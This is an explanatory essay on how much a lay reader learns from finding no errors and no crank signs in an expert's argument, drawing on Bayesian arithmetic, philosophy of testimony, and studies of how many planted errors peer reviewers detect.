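# When "no errors found and not a crank" is enough reason to believe a technical expert

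## What the check is and how much passing it shows

A weak plausibility check is a test that a person without specialist training can apply to an expert's technical argument. The reader looks for mistakes in the argument and considers whether the author is a crank, someone who persistently promotes a mistaken theory and cannot take correction. If the reader finds no error and no sign of a crank, the argument passes. Philosophers call anything we learn by being told, in speech or in writing, testimony. Deference is believing a claim because an expert holds it, without having verified it. A reader who has run the check is still mostly deferring, since she has verified only part of the argument.

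Suppose an accountant spends a winter reading a five-hundred-page book arguing that a machine nobody can yet build is physically possible. She follows most of the algebra, checks a few constants and finds them correct, and skims two chapters of quantum chemistry that she doesn't understand. The author cites standard textbooks, marks his guesses as guesses and answers objections calmly. She finds no mistakes. One such book is *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that future machines could build large products with every atom in a designed place.

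Her check looks for errors in the text and for signs of a crank in the author's manner, training and handling of objections. An author can pass one part and fail the other, since a careful author can be wrong and a crank can copy out pages of correct physics. In *Abrupt Change, Nonsense, Nobels, and Other Topics*, Drexler (1987) advised readers to start with the statements that fall in their own field. He gave correct material there little weight, because it proves only that the author can read and paraphrase standard works. He gave a pattern of clear, major errors much more weight, because it suggests a sloppy habit of thought that may affect the rest of the work. He wanted strict standards for wild-sounding theoretical work.

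Some faults can't be found by reading the text. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) divide a scientific argument into its background theory, the model that the author derives from the theory, and the calculations. An algebra mistake is visible in the text, but an inadequate theory may not be, because the author has applied it correctly and the reader learned it from the same textbooks. Even calculations can go wrong in steps that the text doesn't show. Ord and colleagues mention a data-processing mistake that reversed the handedness of molecules and led to the retraction of five prominent papers on protein structure.

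### Believing, investigating and acting

After reading the book, the accountant might believe that the machine is possible, think the idea is worth investigating, or act on it, for instance by putting her savings into it. These responses need different amounts of evidence, and the case for investigating rests partly on a different kind of evidence.

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* that accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true. Pursuing it means working on it, which a scientist may reasonably do while thinking a rival better supported. Fischer's example is Barry Marshall and Robert Warren, who proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when much research favoured acid as the cause. Their theory was not yet acceptable, but it had considerable potential for further work. Laudan's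 list of attitudes, which *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) quotes, also includes rejecting a theory and merely entertaining it. Entertaining may be the best word for the accountant's state of mind.

A decision to investigate a theory depends heavily on what the work might yield, so it is not simply belief held to a lower standard. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues against equating the two, on the ground that scientists who applied the same criteria to both would always end up pursuing the best established theories. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, whom Fischer quotes, went further, saying that the greater a theory's research potential, the shakier its present standing may be, because so much of what it suggests is untested.

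Several people have looked into Drexler's proposal on these terms, without first deciding that he was right. In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a committee reviewing American nanotechnology policy found that his arguments used accepted science. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such manufacturing systems, but still recommended funding experiments that would link to the long-term vision. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, spoke to five people who knew the subject and described its possible risks without trying to settle the technical merits. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) worked through the book's early chapters and judged that the mathematics seemed to work "enough to be interesting". He noted how few relevant experiments existed and planned to repeat one of them.

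When we act on a claim, the confidence we need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxin with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. We rightly demand far more confidence about the drug. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the term to Carl Hempel.

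Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different lesson from cases like these. The same evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children, so no single level of confidence is right for "accepting" the hypothesis. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities and let people weigh the consequences separately for each decision. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about the strength of the evidence. The objection has some force, since a reader who settles on a figure has decided to stop checking, and how soon she may stop depends on what she wants the figure for. Jeffrey's approach is still more practical for the accountant, who can use one probability to decide both whether to read further and what to do with her savings.

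High stakes can also justify a lower standard. Jeffrey valued knowledge at 1,000 units and the loss from a wasted effort at 1, and found inquiry rational even at a probability of one in a thousand. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, apply similar reasoning to cold fusion, the disputed 1989 claim of nuclear fusion in a tabletop device. They quote the philosopher Heather Douglas, who pointed out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. They argue that missing a cheap, clean source of energy would also be a harm. Some of the three work in the field, which is a reason for caution about their reading of the experiments, but their point about stakes doesn't depend on that reading. The physicist Edward Teller took a similar view at a meeting in October 1989. He thought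 success improbable, wanted the research to continue for the sake of pure science, and considered any talk of applications premature.

Without some limit, this reasoning would require people to pursue any claim whose promoter promised or threatened enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends the principle for large public risks, discusses this objection, known as Pascal's mugging. Part of its reply is that the claimed probabilities of disaster from artificial intelligence are far from tiny. A reader can give that kind of reply only if she has at least a rough probability to cite.

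### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) sets out the rule for forensic evidence, and for the plausibility check it becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

The prior odds are the odds, before the check, that the claim is true. The natural starting point is the base rate, the share of comparable claims that turn out true. P(pass | true) is the probability that a true claim passes, and P(pass | false) is the probability that a false one does. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a true claim passes as a false one. If the ratio is 1, passing the check doesn't change the odds.

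The ratio depends on who is reading. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) recommends that jurors directly use the likelihood ratio a forensic expert gives them, but reports an argument by Lund and Iyer that Bayesian reasoning does not support replacing one's own ratio with someone else's. Whoever is right about juries, the accountant has to use her own ratio. A chemist would probably have spotted an error, but that doesn't help her if no chemist was reading.

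In his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes his own experience as a reader for whom the ratio was about 1. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revisionist ancient history and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, whose theories were just as persuasive but contradicted one another. At most one of these theories could be true, so he knew that false claims in this field regularly passed his check. He decided to ignore how convincing such arguments felt and keep his prior.

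For a less extreme reader, the calculation needs three quantities:

- v is the share of false claims whose fault is visible in the text.
- d is the reader's detection rate, the chance that she notices an error that is there.
- c is the share of false claims whose authors look like cranks.

She catches an error in a share vd of false claims. If a crankish author and a detected error are independent of each other, then:

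P(pass | false) = (1 − c)(1 − vd)

True claims sometimes fail the check too, because readers see errors where there are none. In the examples below, 5% of true claims fail this way, and the prior is 10%. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Reader | v | d | c | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, no visible cranks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 11% |
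| Lay reader, many visible cranks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 90% | 42.5% | 2.12 | 19% |
| Specialist, no visible cranks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 95% | 19% | 5 | 36% |

In the first row, 100 of every 1,000 claims are true and 900 are false. The lay reader passes 95 of the true claims and 765 of the false ones. So 95 of the 860 claims she passes are true, or 11%, compared with 10% before her winter of reading.

In the second row, half of the false claims come from people who look like cranks. The reader also mistakes 5% of sound authors for cranks, so about 90% of true claims (95% of 95%) get through. The 19% result assumes that the reader is equally likely to catch an error in a false claim whether or not its author looks like a crank. Drexler's remark about sloppy thinking gives a reason to doubt this, since cranks probably make more than their share of visible errors. If every error the reader caught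 were in a book she would have rejected anyway for its author's manner, half of the false claims would pass and the figure would drop to about 17%.

The specialist does much better, but the claim is still more likely false than true. The row is also based on the generous assumption that nine faults in ten are visible in the text. With v at 0.5, the same specialist reaches only 16%, and a reader who never missed a visible error would reach 17%. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones answers "No" when asked whether *Nanosystems* contains obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. But he expects the technology to be very much harder to build than its supporters think, partly because many vital components remain "black boxes". A search for mistakes will miss this problem, because a component that nobody has worked out is not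 a mistake in the text.

A lay reader learns more from finding an error than from finding none. She thinks she sees an error in 5% of true claims and 15% of false ones, so the probability that a claim is true falls from 10% to under 4% if it fails her check, but rises only to 11% if it passes. This is the asymmetry in Drexler's rule, and it disappears if the reader is bad enough at finding errors. With v at 0.5 and a detection rate of one in ten, true and false claims both pass 95% of the time, so neither result should change her estimate.

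The prior matters as much as the reader's expertise. The lay reader's ratio of 1.12 raises a prior of 50% to 53% and a prior of 1% to 1.1%. The specialist's ratio of 5 raises the same priors to 83% and 5%. A reader who says she believes a claim because she found nothing wrong with it may be relying on a high prior she has never examined.

The effect on decisions is just as small for the lay reader. When a claim has a 10% chance of being true, acting on it is worthwhile on average only if the gain if it is true is more than nine times the loss if it is false. Her check lowers that threshold to about eight, so her winter's work changes what she should do only when the gain is between about eight and nine times the loss. The specialist's check lowers the threshold to 1.8, which changes many more decisions.

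When an argument concludes that a disaster is very unlikely, even a small chance of a hidden flaw in the argument can make the disaster far more likely than estimated. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the true probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

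Most serious readers choose among published experts, after editors, universities and colleagues have already discarded most of the cranks. For these readers c is near zero, so the first row applies. The 19% in the second row is for someone who samples everything written on a subject and so meets many cranks to discard. The earlier screening may raise the base rate for published claims, but a reader who has allowed for it there cannot count it again because the author seems sane.

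### What the evidence has to supply

How much the accountant has learned therefore depends on four numbers. Her detection rate d is the easiest to study, because experimenters can plant errors in a manuscript and count how many readers find them. Estimating v requires looking at claims that failed and checking whether the fault was in the text or in a premise or data that the text took for granted. The value of c depends on where the reader found the claim and how often people who look like cranks turn out to be right.

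The base rate is the most awkward of the four, because someone has to choose which past claims count as comparable. The National Research Council suggested that Drexler's analysis might belong with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets for space travel, which have since carried people to the Moon, and with present-day studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

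## What a listener needs before accepting an expert's word: four views

The accountant can use Bayes' rule to work out how far her check should move her from her prior. The rule doesn't determine how much she should believe an author before she has checked anything, and philosophers have argued about that since the eighteenth century. None of them thinks we could do without testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony.

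The four views differ on how much work the listener has to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, reductionists treat learning from testimony as similar to inference and place a relatively heavy burden on the listener, while anti-reductionists treat it as more like perception or memory and place a lighter burden on her. Bloggers thinking about persuasive books and articles have proposed two other approaches, giving little weight to arguments we can't judge and thoroughly checking a small part of a case.

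### Accept unless something counts against it

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought we can trust what other people tell us as we trust our own senses, without first proving either reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, he held that God or nature has given people a disposition to tell the truth, a disposition to believe what they hear, and some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

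The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that a listener has no hope of establishing for herself that people generally speak the truth. She could check what Alice told her by asking Bill, but then someone would have to vouch for Bill, and the vouching would either go in a circle or never end. Nor does anyone have time to confirm in person a fair share of what she has learned from others about history, medicine and biology. If people needed such proof before believing others, hardly anyone could justifiably believe what she had only heard or read.

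Tyler Burge gave the position its best-known formula in 1993. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". His reason is that anyone who presents an intelligible message as true is presumably a rational source. The listener doesn't have to know this argument or have any evidence about the speaker. She loses her entitlement to accept the message if she has a defeater, which is information that removes her reason to believe. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, reads Burge as counting only defeaters available to the listener.

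On this view the accountant's check looks sufficient. She understood most of the book, its author presented it as true, and she looked for defeaters and found none. Burge wouldn't have required her to spend the winter reading. But his principle covers only what she can understand, and she didn't understand the two chapters on quantum chemistry.

Critics think the principle excuses gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reader who comes across an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, and another who finds a notebook dropped by aliens that says, in what appears to be English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. Neither reader has a defeater (a reason not to believe the claim), yet it would be irrational for either to believe what she reads. A defender can reply that general knowledge gives us defeaters even for an unknown author, since we all know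 what anonymous blogs are like. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the accountant's position. If she knows that most proposals for machines nobody can yet build have come to nothing, she has the kind of stronger reason for doubt that Burge mentions, and finding no mistakes in the book doesn't remove it.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a listener who hears two experts contradict each other. She may have a default entitlement to believe each of them, but she can't believe both, so she needs evidence about the experts themselves.

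Anti-reductionists also disagree about whether it is enough for the listener to have noticed nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, keep the default in favour of belief but require the listener to be alert enough to respond to a good reason for doubt if there were one. Goldberg later illustrated the point with a woman called Polyanna, who thinks the best of everybody. She has no good reason to doubt what a speaker tells her, but she would have believed it even if she had. Goldberg concluded that her belief isn't justified.

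A reader who couldn't spot an error or recognise a crank would be in Polyanna's position no matter how long she spent on a book. Every claim, true or false, would pass her check, so her likelihood ratio would be 1. The detection rate measures something close to what Goldberg and Henderson require of a listener.

Herbert argues that monitoring is redundant if all we want is a reliable way of forming beliefs. Social norms punish lying, so most speakers are honest and most of what they tell us is true. Similarly, if 90 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, a blindfolded person will usually pick a red one without inspecting each marble first. Inspection would raise her success rate, but Herbert denies that a justified belief has to come from the most reliable method available.

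The argument that monitoring is redundant works only if most of the claims being made are true. Herbert accepts that reliability depends on surroundings, as eyesight depends on light. Even honest engineers are often wrong about what people will be able to build. If only one in ten claims about future technology is true, a reader who accepts them all will be wrong nine times in ten, and monitoring is no longer redundant.

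### Have positive grounds for trusting the speaker

Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) starts from what every competent speaker of a language knows. People sometimes lie or make honest mistakes, and false statements are common on some subjects. On those subjects, we shouldn't infer that a statement is true merely because someone has made it. Fricker calls a blanket right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

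Reductionists trace their position to Hume. Some want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, and so face the circularity problem C. A. J. Coady raised. Fricker agrees that nobody is likely to get such evidence, and asks only for grounds to trust a particular speaker about a particular statement. The speaker must be sincere, and competent enough that if she sincerely made the statement, it would be true. A listener can often find evidence of both without first showing that testimony in general is reliable.

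Fricker allows a listener some default assumptions, provided that the listener stays alert for signs of trouble. The listener may assume that a speaker is sincere, and that he is competent about everyday matters such as his own name or what he had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, the listener may not assume competence and needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

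The design of an unbuilt machine is not an everyday matter, so the accountant needs positive evidence that the author is competent. His manner won't give her much of it. Fricker observes that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, but an honest mistake is harder to detect. An author who marks his guesses as guesses and answers objections calmly gives good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right.

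In Fricker's own method, the listener looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend who has always been reliable reports seeing flying saucers, we wonder whether she has gone crazy, is joking, has fallen for an elaborate trick or really did see them. The accountant can do the same with her author. He may have written the book because he was right, or because he made a mistake in a field where he had no training, or because he became attached to an early idea and stopped looking for reasons against it. Any of these could be true even though she can find no error in his five hundred pages.

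Critics often say Fricker's standard is too high. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable, and a traveller has almost none about a stranger who tells her that her hotel is three blocks away, but both seem justified in believing what they hear. Fricker later exempted young children. Other defenders reply that the traveller knows something about the situation, if not about the stranger. Neither reply helps the accountant, who is an adult reading about a subject on which experts are often wrong.

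Psychologists have raised a more serious doubt about whether listeners can do the monitoring at all. Herbert quotes a review by Bond and DePaulo of 384 research samples in which people judged whether speakers were lying. The judges' accuracy stayed within a few points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. But these experiments test whether people can read a stranger's voice and fidgeting. As Herbert accepts, they don't obviously test whether a listener can notice that a statement conflicts with other things she knows, and the accountant mostly checks for such conflicts.

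### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice, someone who can't judge the technical question directly, could justifiably trust one expert over another. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from an argument. In direct justification, she believes the conclusion because she can see that the premises are true and support it. This is rarely possible, because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that she can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. In indirect justification, she notices who argues better. If one expert can answer all of an opponent's evidence, and the opponent never answers the first expert's, the novice may infer that the first expert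 knows more, even if she can't judge any of the answers. Goldman calls this a non-conclusive sign. He trusts quick, smooth replies much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them even when they don't know more.

The accountant sought direct justification when she checked the constants, and indirect justification when she noted how calmly the author met objections. The indirect evidence is weak when it comes from a single book, because the author chooses which objections to include and nobody can reply to the author's answers.

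Agreement among experts seems easier to use, but Goldman shows that a simple count can mislead. Let X and Y stand for two experts' believing a claim. Their combined likelihood ratio is:

P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)

Suppose that each expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An expert is then four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, so the first expert's belief raises a listener's probability for the claim from 10% to 31%. If the second expert reached the same view independently, her belief raises the probability to 64%. If she believes whatever the first expert believes, her belief adds no evidence and the probability stays at 31%. It also stays at 31% if she adopts only 40% of his beliefs, as long as she is equally likely to adopt the true ones and the false ones. Goldman's examples of such followers are a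 guru's disciples and people who repeat a rumour.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide whom to believe, but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of counting. A clear example is a good graduate student who believes what her supervisor believes, but who probably chose him with some care. Her choice is evidence that he is reliable, and so indirectly evidence for his claim. Goldman's formula can accommodate this, because a follower who picks her leaders well is more likely to be following someone who is right. David Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them and ignore their own information. A cascade can produce a large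 majority that rests on very few independent judgements.

Either way, a competent, independent expert's opinion is much stronger evidence for the accountant than her own reading. In these invented figures, the opinion has a ratio of 4, and her winter of reading has a ratio of 1.12.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who in 2011 defended citizens' ability to judge scientific testimony, relies on credentials more heavily. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) describes her hierarchy of expertise, which rises from bachelor's degrees through master's degrees and doctorates to active researchers and then winners of major grants and awards. Anderson thinks a simple web search will usually show where someone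 stands. She also considers how a speaker deals with rival arguments, which she classes under epistemic responsibility. Her criteria are easier to apply than the accountant's check and bear more directly on competence. They work less well for a proposal that spans several fields, since its author may rank high in one field and have no standing in the others.

Interests are often easy to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who checked a company-sponsored study line by line and found no errors would still have had good reason to discount its conclusion.

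Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice may be unable to judge an expert's answers when they are given, but some become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Someone who is repeatedly right about questions with many possible answers is unlikely to be guessing. An expert who proposes a distant technology may die before anyone can test his main claim, but he has usually made shorter-term predictions that the accountant can check.

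John Hardwig doubts that a novice can get far on her own. His main example in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, then five groups analysed 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Scientists take most of their colleagues' results on trust, so a lay person who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He says that by asking the right questions he might spot a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones".

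This weakens both halves of the check, because the accountant will catch only conspicuous cranks, and if she thinks she has found an error, only people with the author's expertise can tell whether she is right. Hardwig does let her refuse to defer when she has evidence that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, he thinks she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on nonrational grounds. Goldman objects that Hardwig makes trust sound blinder than it is, because a novice who lacks the experts' reasons can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's.

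### Give little weight to arguments one cannot judge

Scott Alexander kept his prior when faced with the arguments of Velikovsky and his rivals about ancient history. He reasoned that finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true if false arguments are just as convincing. He also thinks most people are right to apply a rough version of this rule. A skilled talker could argue an uneducated person into almost anything, so refusing to adopt beliefs that sound weird protects that person from swindlers.

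The conclusion follows only if the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Alexander's experience shows that false arguments in this field very often convinced him, but true ones may have convinced him more often, and even a small difference changes the result. If 95% of true arguments convince a reader and 90% of false ones do, being convinced raises a prior of 10% only to 10.5%, which she may as well ignore. But as with the accountant's check, a failure is more informative than a pass. If the argument doesn't convince her, the probability falls to about 5%. She would lose that information if she stopped reading such arguments.

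The ratio can also be below 1, meaning that false arguments convince the reader more often than true ones. People who promote a false theory for decades may become more persuasive than people who describe a true one with all its qualifications. If 95% of false arguments and 80% of true ones convince the reader, being convinced should lower her probability from 10% to about 9%. This is most likely where writers compete to persuade the public and few of their readers can judge the subject.

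Alexander's rule needs little adjustment to account for these points. When the ratio is close to 1, a reader should give the argument little weight, and that is enough for Alexander's practical purpose. But he overstates the rule when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right, because a reader who keeps a prior of 10% still believes there is a one in ten chance that it is.

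The rule also requires a sensible prior to keep. Alexander took his prior from professors of archaeology, so he relied on credentials and agreement among experts, as Goldman or Anderson might have advised. The accountant can do the same only if enough qualified people have examined her author's proposal. If they haven't, she has to fall back on a base rate for speculative engineering, which nobody has measured very well.

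On Slate Star Codex, Alexander limits the advice. He still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but not when judging notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments in this way. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

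Neil Levy takes the scepticism further and applies it to judging the experts as well as their arguments. Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria point to real signs of reliability and that people use them. His claim is that in a persistent dispute a novice can't use them well without the expertise she lacks:

- Industry spokesmen can be more fluent than scientists, so the better debater may be the worse guide.
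- Dissenters put a scientific consensus down to groupthink, and it takes knowledge of the field to say how much its members ought to rely on one another.
- Both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of those who cast doubt on climate science.
- Both sides also accuse each other of financial motives, and they often dispute the track record itself.

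Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field. Levy argues that a novice who decides between experts is doing much the same thing, with less skill. He thinks people in practice use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts a dissenting institute will trust its fellows. The criteria therefore help only people who already trust the right institutions. Levy would prefer public effort to go into making reliable sources easier to recognise.

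His description fits the accountant uncomfortably well. She was reassured because the author cited standard textbooks and used the correct constants. She extended her trust in the textbooks to him, although nothing in them shows that the machine will work.

Levy's pessimism is strongest for long public disputes. He explains that when a criterion would easily settle a dispute, people have usually applied it already and the dispute has ended. The disputes that remain are therefore unusually hard to settle. A proposal that few people have examined hasn't gone through that selection, so a quick look at the author's qualifications or past predictions may still reveal a good deal. Levy also shows that novices judge experts badly, but not that they do no better than chance. A reader with a ratio of 1.3 judges experts poorly but still has a little evidence.

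### Check a small part in depth

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described "minimal-trust investigations" in a 2021 blog post. In each one, he suspends his trust in other people on a single question and tries to understand the case for and against as far as possible for himself. For example, he went back to the underlying studies to investigate whether insecticide-treated bed nets protect people from malaria. These investigations take far too long to do for more than a handful of beliefs, but he does them because a few are enough to teach him which people and institutions deserve his trust on everything else.

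Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher and blogger, has used a less laborious method on popular non-fiction. In her "epistemic spot checks", she picks some factual claims from a book, looks up the evidence and uses the results to decide how far to trust the rest.

Reductionists can approve of both methods. Fricker accepts that a listener may build up trust in a speaker by independently confirming some of the speaker's statements, though she thinks understanding why a speaker is reliable is better than extending a run of successes. The confirmed statements serve as a small track record of the kind Goldman recommends, and the reader can check them without waiting for a predicted event such as an eclipse.

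Checking a small random sample of claims can help a reader tell a careful author from a careless one. Suppose the careful author gets 2% of his factual claims wrong, the careless one gets 20% wrong, and the reader properly checks ten claims picked at random from a book. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, for the careful author and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, for the careless one. Ten correct claims therefore favour the careful author by a ratio of about 7.6, which is a lot of evidence for a few evenings' work. If exactly two of the ten are wrong, the evidence favours the careless author by about 20 to 1.

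This is evidence about the author's care, but care may be far from enough to make the book's conclusion right. Suppose the book makes 500 claims, and one contains an error that leaves the conclusion unsupported once someone corrects it. A random sample of ten claims has a 2% chance of including that one. The conclusion may also depend on many claims all being true. If it depends on 20 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 67%.

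A sample of claims is more misleading when it isn't random. A reader checks what she can, which in a technical book tends to be textbook material. Drexler warned that getting this material right proves only that the author can read. Early chapters have the same drawback, because authors usually begin with what everyone accepts. The claims may also share a premise. If ten results all follow from one assumption about how a material behaves, a reader can confirm all ten derivations without testing the assumption.

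Random samples are best for learning whether an author is careful. To learn whether his conclusion is true, the accountant would do better to spend the winter on the two or three claims it most depends on. She could trace each to the original experiment and check whether the conditions were like those in the proposed machine. Levy would say that she needs expertise to know which claims matter most, and he would be right about parts of the book. She could ask a chemist to point them out, but then she would have to decide whether to trust the chemist.

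## How many errors careful readers find

The accountant doesn't know what share of errors she catches. Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to measure what share their reviewers catch. Reviewers are the researchers who read a manuscript and advise the editor whether to publish it.

### What journal reviewers find

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who replied found, on average, about a third of the major errors. Two-thirds of them missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

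Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, 1998). On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither step changed the number of weaknesses found. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names were somewhat less likely to recommend rejection, so reviewers' recommendations may have depended on more than the weaknesses they found.

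The largest experiment tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent them three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time.

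These counts probably understate what reviewers can do. A reviewer who has found one fatal error, meaning one whose correction leaves the conclusion unsupported, has little reason to list the others. But many reviewers missed even the most commonly reported error, biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

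Training helped only a little. According to ASAPbio, a group that works to reform peer review, trained reviewers in an earlier trial by Schroter's team found more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

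Telling people exactly what to look for made a much bigger difference. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After a short online course, each checked one manuscript against a list of nine points, such as whether it explained how patients were randomised. Pairs of experienced reviewers decided which points were badly reported. The beginners flagged 84% of those, whereas the journals' own reviewers, about 2.5 per manuscript, had flagged 19%.

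The journals' reviewers had also raised concerns about 20% of the well-reported points. The likelihood ratio for a pass was 0.99, so the editor could learn almost nothing about a point from their silence on it. For the beginners the ratio was 3.8, although they wrongly flagged 37% of the well-reported points. The comparison is a little unfair to the journals' reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these nine points, but the accountant is in a similar position. She is looking for anything wrong in a five-hundred-page book, without a list of points to check. If a chemist wrote her one, she might do quite well on the points it covered.

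### What other readers find

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) studied 260 readers, many of whom had much less experience. Half were medical students, and the rest ranged up to professors. The experimenters gave them a published report of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures, meaning pairs of statements that can't both be true. The report contained 39 discrepancies as published. Readers could find some of them with arithmetic alone. For instance, each patient in a group of 200 makes up 0.5% of it, so a characteristic can't be present in 18.1% of the group.

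The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. Even the discrepancy noticed most often was missed by 82% of them. Nobody noticed that the paper implied a heart-failure class of −24.8 for one patient, on a scale from one to four. Readers who spent longer or had published more papers did only slightly better.

Only 38% of readers found any of the report's 39 discrepancies. If every reader had an independent 4.7% chance of noticing each one, 85% would have found at least one. The actual share was lower because a minority of readers made most of the discoveries. Part of the reason is that many people didn't do the task. Only 30% said afterwards that they had searched both main tables for discrepancies, while others had looked at what the results meant or compared the two groups of patients. The accountant may likewise believe she is checking a derivation when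 she is only following the overall argument.

Discrepancies of this kind are worth finding. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, Cole's group found a median of four in retracted trial reports and zero in comparable unretracted ones. Discrepancies are also hard to avoid. Times Higher Education reported that a reader found three mistakes in the paper itself almost as soon as it appeared and wondered whether the authors had planted them as a test.

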